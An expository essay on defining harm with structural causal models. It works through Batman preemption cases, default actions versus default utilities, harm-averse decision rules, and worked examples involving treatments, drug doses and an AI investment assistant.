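# Defaults and normality in causal definitions of harm

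## Causal models, and why comparing with what would have happened is not enough

Most definitions of harm decide whether an act or event left a person worse off by comparing the person's actual situation with some other situation. Philosophers disagree about which other situation to use. The obvious choice is what would have happened without the act or event, and much of the literature is about whether that choice gives the right answer in a handful of awkward cases.

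The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act uses "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, according to *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2024), and the Commission reported that stakeholders wanted the word defined. Since 2022 several researchers have built definitions of harm on structural causal models, which represent mathematically how events depend on one another. The leading definitions add a default, a standard of comparison that the causal facts alone do not supply. They need one because causal models deal well with one of the two best-known problems about harm but do not solve the other.

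### A forest fire in equations

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Each variable stands for a feature of the world and takes one of several values. Exogenous variables get their values from factors outside the model, while each endogenous variable gets its value from its own equation. A context is a particular setting of the exogenous variables. As long as no variable influences itself through a loop, the context and the equations together determine the value of every variable, and solving the equations in order gives those values.

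Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, works through a forest fire example. An arsonist drops a lit match in a dry forest, and lightning strikes a tree. Let MD = 1 if the arsonist drops the match, L = 1 if lightning strikes, and FF = 1 if the forest burns (each variable is 0 otherwise). The context sets both MD and L to 1. If the fire needs both, the equation is FF = min(L, MD), and the forest burns because min(1, 1) = 1.

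To find out what would have happened without the match, we replace the equation for MD with MD = 0, leave everything else unchanged and solve again. Now FF = min(1, 0) = 0, so there is no fire. This replacement is called an intervention and is written MD ← 0. The formula [MD ← 0](FF = 0) means that FF would be 0 if MD were set to 0, and the prefix (M, u) ⊨ means that the formula after it is true in model M and context u.

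The match is a but-for cause of the fire because both occurred and there would have been no fire without the match. In general, X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome φ if both hold and there is some other value x′ such that φ would fail if X were set to x′. Courts use the same test. By this test, the lightning is also a but-for cause of the fire.

Suppose instead that either the match or the lightning is enough, so that FF = max(L, MD). The forest still burns when both occur. It would also burn without the match, since max(1, 0) = 1, and without the lightning, since max(0, 1) = 1. Neither is a but-for cause any longer, although it would be odd to conclude that the fire had no cause.

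### Batman's heart attack

The same problem is sharper in cases of preemption, where one event causes an outcome that a second event would otherwise have caused. Writers on harm keep returning to an example from a 2012 paper by the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman drops dead of a heart attack. A millisecond later, a flaming cannonball hits his body, and it would have killed him if he had still been alive.

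Beckers, Chockler and Halpern model the case with five variables. H is the heart attack and C the cannonball's arrival; the context sets both to 1. S records that Batman dies of the heart attack, K that the cannonball kills him, and D that he dies. The equations are:

S = H
K = ¬S ∧ C
D = S ∨ K

The middle equation represents the timing, because the cannonball can kill Batman only if his heart has not already stopped. Solving the model three ways gives these values.

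| | H | C | S | K | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| H set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H set to 0, K held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is the but-for test. The heart attack fails it, because without the heart attack the cannonball would have killed Batman. The third row also removes the heart attack but holds fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill Batman, and in that case he lives.

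Halpern's definition of an actual cause generalizes the third row. X = x is an actual cause of φ in model M and context u if three conditions hold.

- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The supposed cause and the outcome both occurred.
- AC2: there is a set W of variables, with actual values w, and another value x′ for X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ. With the variables in W frozen as they actually were, changing X would have prevented the outcome.
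- AC3: X is minimal, so that no part of it satisfies the other conditions by itself. Without this clause, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, then so does dropping the cigarette and sneezing.

For Batman, W contains only K. The cannonball's arrival is not a cause, because S = 1 whatever the value of C, and Batman then dies whichever variables are frozen at their actual values. If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so any single event that passes that test is an actual cause. In the forest fire where either the match or the lightning is enough, the definition counts the two together as a cause and each of them as part of a cause.

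Earlier versions of the definition let the modeller set the other variables to values they did not actually have, for example by imagining that the cannonball was never fired. Those versions needed an extra clause to keep the idle cannonball from counting as a cause. Allowing only actual values makes that clause unnecessary.

The verdict depends on including S and K in the model. With the cruder equation D = H ∨ C, the heart attack and the cannonball play the same role, as the match and the lightning do, and the mathematics gives no reason to favour one over the other. Halpern also does not prove that his definition is the right one. He knows of no convincing way to argue that it is, and aims only to show that it is useful.

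### The counterfactual comparative account and Bradley's two complaints

The counterfactual comparative account applies the but-for test to wellbeing. As Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) put it in *Doing Harm*, an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had the event not occurred. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) call this the most widely accepted definition and build their own on it. According to Adam Wingårdh's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), accounts of this family are still dominant.

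Beckers and colleagues translate the account into causal models. Let O be the outcome for the person. X = x harms her if X = x and O = o actually happened, some other value x′ would have led to a different outcome o′, and her utility (a number for how good the outcome is for her) is lower in o than in o′. This version counts slightly more cases as harm than the original, because it accepts any alternative value in the model, while philosophers usually consider only the alternative that would in fact have come about. Suppose the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes and would otherwise have sprayed both, though he could also have left Batman alone. The spraying harms Batman on the formal reading, because leaving him alone was among the options, but not on the philosophers' reading.

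Bradley's first complaint is that the account implies Batman's fatal heart attack did not harm him, because he would have died anyway. His second concerns failures to benefit, in which someone does not give a person a good they could have given. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, who would have been happy to have them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not kept the clubs, so the account counts keeping them as a harm. Bradley finds this implausible, and many agree. He came to think the notion of harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" that moral philosophers should replace with better-behaved notions.

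Causal models answer the complaint about preemption directly by letting us keep the comparison of utilities and replace but-for causation with actual causation. The heart attack caused Batman to be dead rather than alive, and he would be better off alive, so the heart attack harmed him. Richens and colleagues reach a similar result by another technique. In their example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, so Bob loses his clubs whether or not Alice acts. Richens and colleagues block the causal path from Alice's act to Eve's, which holds Eve to what she actually did (nothing). Bob would then have kept his clubs if Alice had not stolen them, so Alice harmed him.

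Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, does not think the account needs rescuing here. He holds that the heart attack harms Batman in one respect but not overall, since he would have died a moment later anyway. Bradley grants that Batman, told in advance that one or the other would kill him, probably would not care which. Hanna's position is harder to defend in a case that Bradley takes from Alastair Norcross. An enraged man chokes a philosopher, whom he would have dismembered if he had not had anger-management training. On the account, the choking is a benefit. Hanna's solution, which is limited to acts done freely, is to compare the choking with a situation in which the man does not try to hurt the philosopher at all. That may well be the right comparison, but it is not what would have happened in the story, so Hanna, who defends the bare comparison, has had to use a different one here.

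In the golf clubs case, let GGC = 1 if Batman gives Robin the clubs and O = 1 if Robin has them, with O = GGC. Batman keeps the clubs, so both variables are 0. Setting GGC to 1 would make O equal 1, so Batman's keeping the clubs is a but-for cause of Robin's not having them. There is no backup cause and no other event to hold fixed. This case requires removing a harm, and moving to actual causation cannot do that, because every but-for cause of this kind is already an actual cause. The move can only add harms, as it did with the heart attack.

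Defenders of the account have a partial reply. Carlson and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of it, discuss a case in which Clark considers giving Jimmy a fifty-dollar bill and decides against it. Had Clark not made that decision, he might have dithered or forgotten about it, and Jimmy would be no richer. So the account does not count every withheld gift as a harm. But the reply works only if Jimmy's not receiving the money is not an event. If it is an event, it harms him, and even if he had received the fifty dollars, he would still be harmed by not receiving a thousand.

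This escape is not available in a causal model. 0 is a value of GGC like any other, and an intervention sets GGC to 1 regardless of what Batman's state of mind would have been. Adding a third value for "never thought about it" doesn't help either, because the formal version needs only one better alternative, and giving the clubs is still available. The formal account is therefore more vulnerable to the problem than the informal one it translates.

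In a variant from Carlson and colleagues, Batman owns two new sets of golf clubs, one very good and one superb. He gives Robin the very good set, but would otherwise have given him the superb one. The account implies that Batman's present harmed Robin, even though Robin is much better off than he was that morning.

### The argument for defaults

Beckers and colleagues turn this difficulty into an argument by comparing the golf clubs with a second story. Batman considers tipping his waiter but decides to keep the money. But for that decision, the waiter would have received a tip and been better off.

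1. The two cases have the same equations. One two-valued variable for the act fixes one two-valued variable for the outcome, and in both stories the act variable is 0.
2. The two cases can have the same utilities, say 1 for having the good and 0 for going without.
3. People judge the cases differently. Robin has suffered no harm, and a waiter in the United States, who almost always gets a tip and depends on tips for much of his income, has.
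4. A definition that takes in only equations, context and utilities must return the same verdict whenever these are the same.
5. So no such definition agrees with both judgements.

Step 4 is close to a truism and step 5 follows, which leaves the first three open to dispute.

Step 1 still holds if the models are made more detailed. Extra variables removed the false symmetry between the heart attack and the cannonball, but they would not remove this one. A modeller could add a variable for the custom of tipping, but when Batman keeps the money, the waiter goes without it whether or not the custom exists. Under a definition that uses only the equations, the new variable would therefore have no bearing on the outcome. To make the custom count, the definition would need a rule that gives it special treatment, and that rule would in effect be a default.

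Step 2 looks vulnerable because waiters live on their tips and nobody lives on gifts of golf clubs. We can make the losses equal by changing the story so that the golfer is keener or the waiter richer. A neater comparison uses two waiters, one in the United States and one in a European country where nobody expects a tip. The bill is the same, and a tip would benefit each waiter equally, but neither gets one. Beckers and colleagues think it plausible that the American waiter is harmed and the European one is not, even though the equations are the same and, if we stipulate it, so are the utilities. This comparison also rules out a repair that Hanna mentions, on which a loss must reach a certain size to count as harm, because the two losses are the same size.

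If the argument has a weak point, it is step 3, which rests on the writers' own intuitions. Beckers and colleagues appeal to how the tip case strikes people who live in the United States, but cite no survey. The golf-clubs judgement is widely, though not universally, accepted among philosophers.

The argument about harm comes from an earlier one about causation. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern described pairs of stories whose equations match variable for variable, even though people judge what caused what differently in each. He concluded that there must be more to causation than the equations. The argument about harm has the same form, except that the information found to be insufficient includes utilities as well as equations.

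### Two ways out

One response is to include a default in the definition, which can then treat Robin and the waiter differently, because Robin's default is to have no clubs and the American waiter's is to have his tip. Beckers and colleagues add that a small change in the background reverses the verdict about the golf clubs. If Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received a set of clubs at the start of every season, it sounds quite plausible that he is harmed when none arrive.

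The other response is to give up one of the judgements. Hanna gives up the one about the golf clubs, arguing that the Joker harms Robin by preventing him from getting a benefit, and does so only by changing Batman's mind. Batman's change of mind has the same effect on Robin as the Joker's meddling, so if one harms Robin, so does the other. Hanna suspects that people resist this conclusion because they moralise harm, applying the word more readily to acts that are wrong or ill-meant, and Batman has done nothing wrong. But harm doesn't require wrongdoing, since a falling boulder harms the person beneath it.

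Klocksiem looks for a middle position. In *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012), he lets context settle which alternative is relevant. He later proposed that Robin is harmed although Batman does not harm him. Carlson and colleagues reply that someone who does a thing that is a harm to Robin thereby harms Robin, just as someone who performs a kick thereby kicks.

If we instead gave up the judgement about the waiter, we would need something like a rule that withholding a good never harms. That rule implausibly implies that a hospital doctor who forgets to give medicine to a patient in his charge does not harm the patient.

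De Villiers-Botha (2018), a reply to Hanna also titled *Harm*, objects to treating Bradley's complaints separately. It traces the problems of preemption and failure to benefit to one source, the account's supposed neutrality about what wellbeing consists in. If that is right, a causal repair for one and a default for the other would address two symptoms and leave their common cause in place. The calculations above count somewhat against this, since freezing K settles the heart attack case without any theory of wellbeing beyond the assumption that Batman prefers to be alive.

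Hanna's position is consistent, and the argument from matching equations does not refute it, but its drawback is clearer when larger sums are involved. If Batman had intended to give Robin a fortune, then on Hanna's view his change of mind does Robin a very large harm. Hanna accepts this but denies that a large harm must be morally weighty. He allows that judging its moral weight may require theories of desert and of rights. The information that a default would have supplied is therefore still needed, but only later, when deciding which harms matter. A philosopher may find this arrangement tidier, but someone drafting a rule that forbids harm needs the information earlier, when deciding what counts as harm.

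### Where a default can enter

A definition of harm built on a causal model can include a default in any of three parts of the model.

Richens and colleagues have the evaluator specify a default action, and they define harm as the shortfall from what that action would have produced. If the default is that Batman keeps his clubs, keeping them cannot harm Robin, because the actual and default actions are the same. Beckers and colleagues instead use a default utility, a level of wellbeing, and an event can harm a person only if it leaves her below that level. Robin without clubs is at his default level, while the American waiter without a tip is below his. The two approaches agree on these simple cases but can disagree on others, since a standard action can end very badly for the person it affects.

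Halpern's default from 2008 applies earlier, in deciding what caused what. It is a normality ordering, a ranking of whole situations from more to less normal, and an alternative counts in the search for causes only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. Beckers and colleagues give an example that shows why such a ranking might be useful. An officer has two soldiers, one of them an enemy spy who will do the opposite of whatever he hears, so the victim dies whether or not the officer gives the order to shoot. It sounds right to call the officer a cause of the death if he gives the order, and much less so if he refrains, although the structure is the same. A ranking can separate the two, and in principle it could also separate the golf clubs case from the tip case. If giving away golf clubs ranks as less normal than keeping them, Batman's keeping them does not count as a cause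 of Robin's not having them, and the question of harm does not arise.

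## Harm measured against a default action

In the definition of harm that Richens and colleagues propose, the evaluator chooses the default action, which need not be inaction. To measure harm, we would normally compare a medicine with a placebo, but we would compare a negligent doctor's decisions with standard clinical practice. The default can also be a policy, which fixes an action for each kind of case.

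A question about harm, or "harm query", needs three inputs: a causal model, a utility function for the person affected and a default action. The evaluator may also specify a set of causal paths, so that only some of the routes from the action to the outcome count. Richens and colleagues compare choosing a default to choosing the control group in a drug trial. A treatment's effectiveness depends on what it is compared with, and the mathematics of treatment effects does not determine which control group to use. Their definition of harm likewise leaves the default to the practitioner, and they offer no general method for choosing one.

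The choice of paths matters when other people react to the action. Alice's theft of Bob's golf clubs counted as a harm because the path through Eve's reaction was left out. Suppose instead that Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, too far away to stop her, shoots him to spare him the pain. The equations are the same as for a theft in which Alice takes one of Bob's two dollars and so stops Eve from taking both. Richens and colleagues leave out the path through Eve for the theft but keep it for the shooting, because Alice fired only to prevent the torture. The resulting verdicts both seem right, but they depend on Alice's motives, which the model does not represent. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who can choose paths freely can tailor the result, and they want a principled way to choose them.

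### The formula

Write a for the action taken, ā for the default action, x for the known circumstances that the action cannot affect (a patient's medical history, say) and y for the outcome. Y_ā is the outcome that the default would have produced, and U is the person's utility. The harm done by a, given that y happened, is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default might have produced. An integral replaces the sum when outcomes vary continuously.

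To apply the formula, we use what happened to update our beliefs about the hidden factors in the model. For example, if a patient dies after taking a drug, she is more likely to have been allergic to it. We then replace the action with the default, solve the equations again and calculate how much worse off she is than she would have been under each possible outcome. The harm is the probability-weighted average of these shortfalls.

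The max with zero stops gains from cancelling losses. Suppose a drug leaves one patient ten points better off than a placebo would have, and another ten points worse off. The average difference is zero, but the expected harm is five points per patient. The expected benefit, written b and given by the same formula with the two utilities swapped, is also five.

To estimate harm before acting, we average h over the outcomes that the action might produce. The first theorem in *Counterfactual harm* links the two averages to ordinary expected utility:

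E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x] = E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x]

An action's advantage over the default in expected utility equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. The proof uses little more than the identity max{0, z} − max{0, −z} = z, which is true of any number z, so the theorem holds for any default. Someone who maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent to harm as such, and will accept any increase in harm that comes with an equal increase in benefit.

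Later researchers have reused the formula. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), for instance, uses it to measure a decision's expected harm, relative to a baseline decision, under an AI system's own model of the world.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

A disease kills half of the patients who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The recovery rate under treatment 1 is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same as under treatment 2. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors nonetheless systematically favour treatment 1.

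Their causal model gives each patient three hidden traits, independent of one another. Half of all patients are robust and will recover without treatment. Forty per cent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Once we know a patient's traits, we know what would happen to her under each option. Of every 100 patients:

| | Live, and would have lived untreated | Live, but would have died untreated | Die, but would have lived untreated | Die, and would have died untreated |
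|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Treatment 2 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

If survival has utility 1, death has utility 0, and the default is no treatment, then treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.4. For both treatments, benefit minus harm is 0.3, which equals the increase in the recovery rate from 0.5 to 0.8, as the theorem implies. For a patient who died after treatment 2, the expected harm is 0.5, because half of the allergic patients would have lived without treatment.

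A clinical trial could not produce this table. It would show recovery rates of 50%, 80% and 80%, but no patient is both treated and untreated, so it would not show which patients died of the treatment and which died of the disease. The harm of 0.1 depends on the assumption that allergy and robustness are independent. With the same trial results, the harm would be 0.2 if only robust patients were allergic and 0 if no robust patients were allergic. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) points out that, in general, even a perfectly executed randomised experiment only puts bounds on counterfactual harm.

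Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound when the causal model is unknown. Here the bound is the smaller of the proportion who survive untreated (0.5) and the proportion who die under treatment (0.2). It is 0.2 for both treatments, so the cautious version of the method rates them as equally harmful. Treatment 1 counts as harmless only under the example's stipulation that it has no effect on the patients it fails to cure.

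### Giving harm extra weight

To make an agent care about harm, Richens and colleagues replace the utility with a harm-penalised utility:

V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ · h(a, x, y)

The coefficient λ measures the agent's harm aversion. At λ = 0 the agent maximises ordinary expected utility, and at any positive value it requires 1 + λ units of additional benefit for each additional unit of harm. A negative λ would describe an agent that seeks harm. In the example, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so an agent with any positive harm aversion prefers treatment 1.

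If treatment 1 is unavailable, a high harm aversion λ can lead to more deaths. Leaving the patient untreated scores 0.5, and treatment 2 scores higher only if λ is below 3. An agent with a higher λ leaves patients untreated, and 50 of every 100 die. Treatment 2 would have cut the deaths to 20, but the agent rejects it because the agent would have caused 10 of those 20.

Statisticians have argued over the same rule in personalised medicine. According to *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), Dawid and Senn defend the standard practice of treating whenever treatment raises the average recovery rate. Mueller and Pearl want the probability of harm to count for more than the probability of benefit. Their proposal seems to amount to treating only if the probability of benefit is more than 1 + λ times the probability of harm, which makes withholding treatment the default action.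 *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) quotes Dawid and Senn's description of the counterfactual approach as "dangerously misguided" and replies with a proof that decisions of this kind can satisfy a coherent set of axioms. It leaves the choice of utility function, and presumably the choice of default, to the decision-maker.

### An assistant that manages Alice's money

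Richens and colleagues compare three ways an AI assistant could choose what to do with an investment. Alice invests $80 and expects a normally distributed return with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply her investment by any factor K from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to her return for certain, or cancel the investment and give her back $80.

An assistant that maximises the expected return picks K = 20. Alice's expected return is then $2,000, but if she would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

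A risk-averse assistant subtracts the variance times a risk-aversion coefficient from the expected return. It multiplies the investment when the coefficient is low and cancels it once the coefficient passes about 0.003. It never makes the $10 trade, although the trade leaves Alice better off in every case. The trade doesn't remove the market's ordinary ups and downs, and the assistant counts these against the trade even though they would have occurred anyway.

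The harm-averse assistant maximises the harm-penalised utility, and its default action is to leave the investment alone (K = 1). Multiplying the investment by 20 harms Alice only when the market return is negative, and the expected harm is about $158. The $10 trade does no harm. The assistant multiplies by 20 if λ, the weight on harm, is below about 11.9 and makes the trade otherwise, so it never cancels the investment.

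Richens and colleagues present this as an improvement on risk aversion, and it does handle the trade correctly. But harm aversion does not make the assistant especially cautious. At λ = 10, where a dollar of harm counts as much as eleven dollars of benefit, the assistant still stakes twenty times what Alice chose to invest, with about a 16% chance of multiplying a loss.

The assistant's good behaviour also depends on its default. The table shows expected harms in dollars for two more defaults, using the same formula and market.

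| Default | Harm of leaving alone | Harm of the $10 trade | Harm of multiplying by 20 | Harm of cancelling | What a harm-averse assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the investment alone | 0 | 0 | 158 | 51 | Multiplies by 20 if λ is below 11.9, otherwise trades |
| Make the $10 trade | 10 | 0 | 160 | 57 | Multiplies by 20 if λ is below 11.8, otherwise trades |
| Cancel and return $80 | 31 | 27 | 180 | 0 | Multiplies by 20 if λ is below 10.7, otherwise cancels |

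If the default action is to make the trade, the assistant's behavior hardly changes, but an assistant that does nothing now counts as harming Alice by $10. Someone might defend that default by arguing that a competent adviser would have spotted the trade.

Making cancellation the default also changes the assistant's behaviour. Every market loss then counts as harm done by the assistant, since Alice would otherwise have had her $80. A strongly harm-averse assistant cancels, and no value of λ leads it to make the free $10 trade. Richens and colleagues criticised risk aversion for the same behaviour. Cancellation is a defensible default, because a cautious regulator might hold that an automated system should keep a client's money in cash until she approves something else. The formula separates the harm the assistant does from the harm the market does only after someone has decided that being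 in the market is Alice's normal position.

### Drug doses and changed conditions

Richens and colleagues also applied the method to a dose-response model for aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Other researchers had fitted the model to a meta-analysis of randomised trials in schizoaffective patients. It predicts the reduction in symptoms at each daily dose and allows the drug's effect to vary between patients. The default is a dose of zero. The best dose is 19.3 mg a day without harm aversion and 17.3 mg with harm aversion set to λ = 100. Near the best dose, a small improvement in symptoms comes with a large increase in harm, so a somewhat lower dose can cut the expected harm by 90% while reducing the average effect by only 2%.

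Moving the dose by 2 mg takes such a large λ because the expected harm is very small. With the published parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is roughly 0.005 points on the symptom scale, against an average improvement of about 10.4 points. Richens and colleagues defend a large coefficient on the grounds that medicine requires a high ratio of benefit to harm. The same coefficient would be disastrous in their other medical example, where an agent with λ = 100 and only treatment 2 to offer would treat nobody.

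The paper's remaining theorems concern what happens when conditions change, and they use two definitions. An objective is factual if anyone can compute it from records of actions, circumstances and outcomes, as with a recovery rate or a reward based on human ratings. An action is strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and strictly less expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful when treatment 1 is available and the default is no treatment.

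- Theorem 2: an agent that maximises the harm-penalised utility with a positive λ never takes a strictly harmful action, in any environment and with any default.
- Theorem 3: an agent that simply maximises the person's utility can end up taking strictly harmful actions after some change in how actions lead to outcomes. The theorem assumes that outcomes matter enough to the person for the choice of action alone not to settle how well off she is.
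- Theorem 4: when there are at least two actions besides the default, the same holds for every factual objective, even if the agent retrains after the change.

The proof of Theorem 4 constructs pairs of environments in which each action produces the same distribution of outcomes but the harms differ. For example, treatment 2 has a harm of 0.2 if only robust patients have the allergy and 0 if only the others do, but 80% of patients recover in both cases. A factual objective therefore gives treatment 2 the same score in both environments, despite the difference in harm.

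Risk aversion can also increase harm. A penalty on variance happens to favour lower doses of aripiprazole, much as harm aversion does. But if untreated patients varied widely in how they fared and higher doses reduced that variation, a risk-averse agent would pick a dose that is both less effective and more harmful than the one that maximises average improvement.

The theorems show that damaging changes exist, but not how common they are. The argument for Theorem 4 also implies that if two environments produce the same outcomes for every action, the harm-averse agent cannot learn which one it is in from any amount of outcome data. Theorem 2 shows that this agent avoids strictly harmful actions, but it assumes that the agent knows the true causal model. The theorem also holds for any default, including bad ones. If cancellation is the default, for example, the assistant that cancels Alice's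 investment does not take a strictly harmful action.

### Can the default action do harm?

Beckers and colleagues object that on this definition anyone who performs the default action does no harm. This follows directly from the formula, and it was a welcome result when Batman kept his golf clubs. They imagine a doctor who prescribes a medicine to a patient, who then has a very rare allergic reaction far worse than her original condition. The doctor did what she should have done, but she clearly harmed the patient. Yet the obvious default is to prescribe the medicine, so the definition implies that the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues had themselves named clinical guidelines as a possible default.

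In an appendix, Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison and need not be the morally preferable action. An action does no harm compared with itself, just as a drug has no effect compared with itself, but that is no reason to call the action harmless. Each question about harm has its own default, which is usually clear from the wording and setting. They illustrate this with several cases involving two treatments.

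- A patient receives treatment 1 and dies. If the question is whether the treatment harmed her, the comparison is with no treatment, and the harm is 0.
- The guidelines require treatment 1, but the doctor gives nothing and the patient dies. Here the comparison is with treatment 1, which would have saved 60% of such patients, so the harm is 0.6.
- The guidelines recommend treatment 2, the doctor follows them, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. If the question is what the drug did to her, the comparison is with no treatment and the harm is 0.5.
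- A bystander with no duty of care leaves a patient untreated, and she dies. The default is not treating, so the harm is 0, though the failure to help may still be reprehensible.

This answers the objection as Beckers and colleagues put it. The doctor did harm the allergic patient relative to leaving her untreated, and the definition does not require the guideline to be the default. But much of the judgement now goes into choosing the default, before the calculation starts. The doctor's duty sets the default when she gives no treatment. When she gives treatment 2, Richens and colleagues set that duty aside, because the question seems to be about the drug. A hospital's lawyer could reasonably ask whether the doctor harmed the patient compared with what the guidelines required, and the answer would be no. Both answers are correct, so an inquiry that has to return one finding needs a further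 reason to prefer one question to the other.

### Choosing among several actions

The other objection, from Beckers and colleagues, concerns future decisions. If the default is not to treat, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, so not treating would be preferable to treatment 2. They find this conclusion at odds with intuition and established medical practice.

This objection goes too far as a criticism of the full decision rule, because Richens and colleagues do not propose minimising harm alone. Their harm-penalised utility also counts the large benefit lost by treating nobody. The objection does hold against their rule once λ exceeds 3, and they recommend values far above that for medicine. It applies fully to a rule that only minimises harm.

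Could the hospital escape by choosing a better default? An investigator looking into one death can pick the comparison that suits the question. Someone choosing among three options has to use one default for all of them. If each option has its own baseline, benefit minus harm no longer measures how much better one option is than another, and λ stops being a rate of exchange between the two. The choice of that single default then affects the ranking. In the same model of the two treatments, the expected harms are:

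| Default | Harm of no treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 |

If either treatment is the default, withholding treatment becomes the most harmful option, which answers the objection. But if treatment 2 is the established therapy and serves as the default, a harm-averse doctor prefers it to treatment 1 at every positive λ, because the two have the same recovery rate and patients who die under treatment 1 but would have survived treatment 2 now count as harmed. The result that introduced the approach, that harm aversion explains why doctors favour treatment 1, therefore depends on using no treatment as the baseline. Medicine conventionally reports a drug's harms against a placebo, which is a good reason to use that baseline, but a designer in a field without such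 a convention would need other reasons.

Recent work has tried to define harm without a fixed default. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares any two actions, one of which does better on average, and counts an individual as harmed if that action turns out worse for them. By this definition, treatment 2 again harms 10% of people when compared with no treatment. Withholding the treatment does not count as harm, because the definition covers only the action that does better on average. The definition cannot compare the two treatments, because they do equally well on average.

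*Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* calls the usual counterfactual notion of harm inadequate for decisions with more than two options, partly because its rankings can be circular. It favours a measure based on the average outcome of each action taken separately, which trials can estimate. This measure needs no assumptions about which patients would have lived untreated, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish a treatment that kills a fifth of its patients from one that kills none if both have the same recovery rate.

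## Harm measured against a default level of wellbeing

Beckers and colleagues define harm using a default utility for the person affected, rather than the agent's standard conduct. This handles the case in which a doctor gives a patient standard medicine that sets off a rare allergic reaction. The reaction leaves the patient below any plausible default and worse off than she would have been without the medicine, so the doctor harmed her.

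### Three conditions

The definition uses a causal model with a single variable O that records the whole outcome for the person, a function U that gives each outcome a utility, and a number d that is the default utility. The utilities are usually the person's own, but when we ask whether a parent harms a child by refusing her ice cream, we may prefer the parent's view of what is good for the child.

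The definition also uses a contrastive version of actual causation. X = x rather than x′ causes O = o rather than o′ if x and o both happened, and if switching X to x′ would have produced o′, possibly with some other variables frozen at their actual values. Given that, X = x harms a person if some alternative x′ satisfies two conditions:

- H1: U(o) < d. The actual outcome is below the default.
- H2: X = x rather than x′ causes O = o rather than some outcome o′, and U(o) < U(o′). The act caused this outcome rather than a better one.

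X = x strictly harms her if the same alternative also meets a third condition:

- H3: U(o) ≤ U(o″), where o″ is the outcome that x′ would have produced with nothing frozen. The alternative would not in fact have turned out worse.

H2 comes almost unchanged from the philosopher Thomas Bontly, while H1 is new. In the golf clubs case, H2 holds because Robin would have been better off if Batman had given him the clubs. H1 fails because Robin's default is to have no clubs, so his actual utility is equal to d, not below it. If Robin is the caddy who gets a new set every season, d rises to the utility of having clubs, so both conditions hold and Batman harms him.

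### Why H1 and H2 belong together

H2 without H1 would again count failures to benefit as harms, since Batman had an option that was better for Robin and did not take it. H1 without H2 would also count too many events as harms, because any event that caused an outcome below someone's default would harm her. For some diseases, surgery can bring only temporary relief, and if it fails the patient dies. The patient's default, like anyone's, is to be alive and healthy. Temporary relief is below that default, so the surgeon would harm the patient by succeeding. H2 rules this out because the surgeon had no option with a better result.

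The default can also be achievable and still be the wrong comparison. Beckers and colleagues take an example from Carlson and colleagues in which Barney, who has a painful disease, takes pill A on Monday but skips pill B on Tuesday because he was misinformed. Both pills together would have cured him completely, pill A alone cures him partly, and nothing would have helped without pill A. Pill A caused the partial cure, which is worse than the full cure that is Barney's default. But the only alternative to taking pill A was not taking it, which would have been worse, so H2 is not met and pill A did not harm him.

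Under the definition, skipping pill B on Tuesday does harm him, because he had already taken pill A and pill B would then have cured him. Tuesday seems the right place to locate the mistake.

### Betty's broken arm

Betty is drowning in a fast river. Veronica pulls her out by the arm, accidentally fracturing it. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who devised the case, holds that the rescue harmed Betty, since Veronica could have pulled her out without breaking anything. Under the definition with a default utility, whether the rescue harmed Betty depends on which options the model contains and where the default is set.

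| Veronica's options | Betty's default | Does the rescue harm Betty? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her, or save her with a broken arm | Any | No, H2 fails |
| The same, plus saving her unhurt | Alive and unhurt | Yes |
| The same, plus saving her unhurt | Alive with a broken arm | No, H1 fails |
| The same, plus saving her unhurt | Drowned | No, H1 fails |

Whether a clean rescue was possible is mostly a question of fact, although Beckers and colleagues expect reasonable people to disagree about it. Choosing the default is harder. They consider only the highest and lowest of the three defaults, and call the lowest "quite defensible" because getting out alive was presumably all that mattered to Betty.

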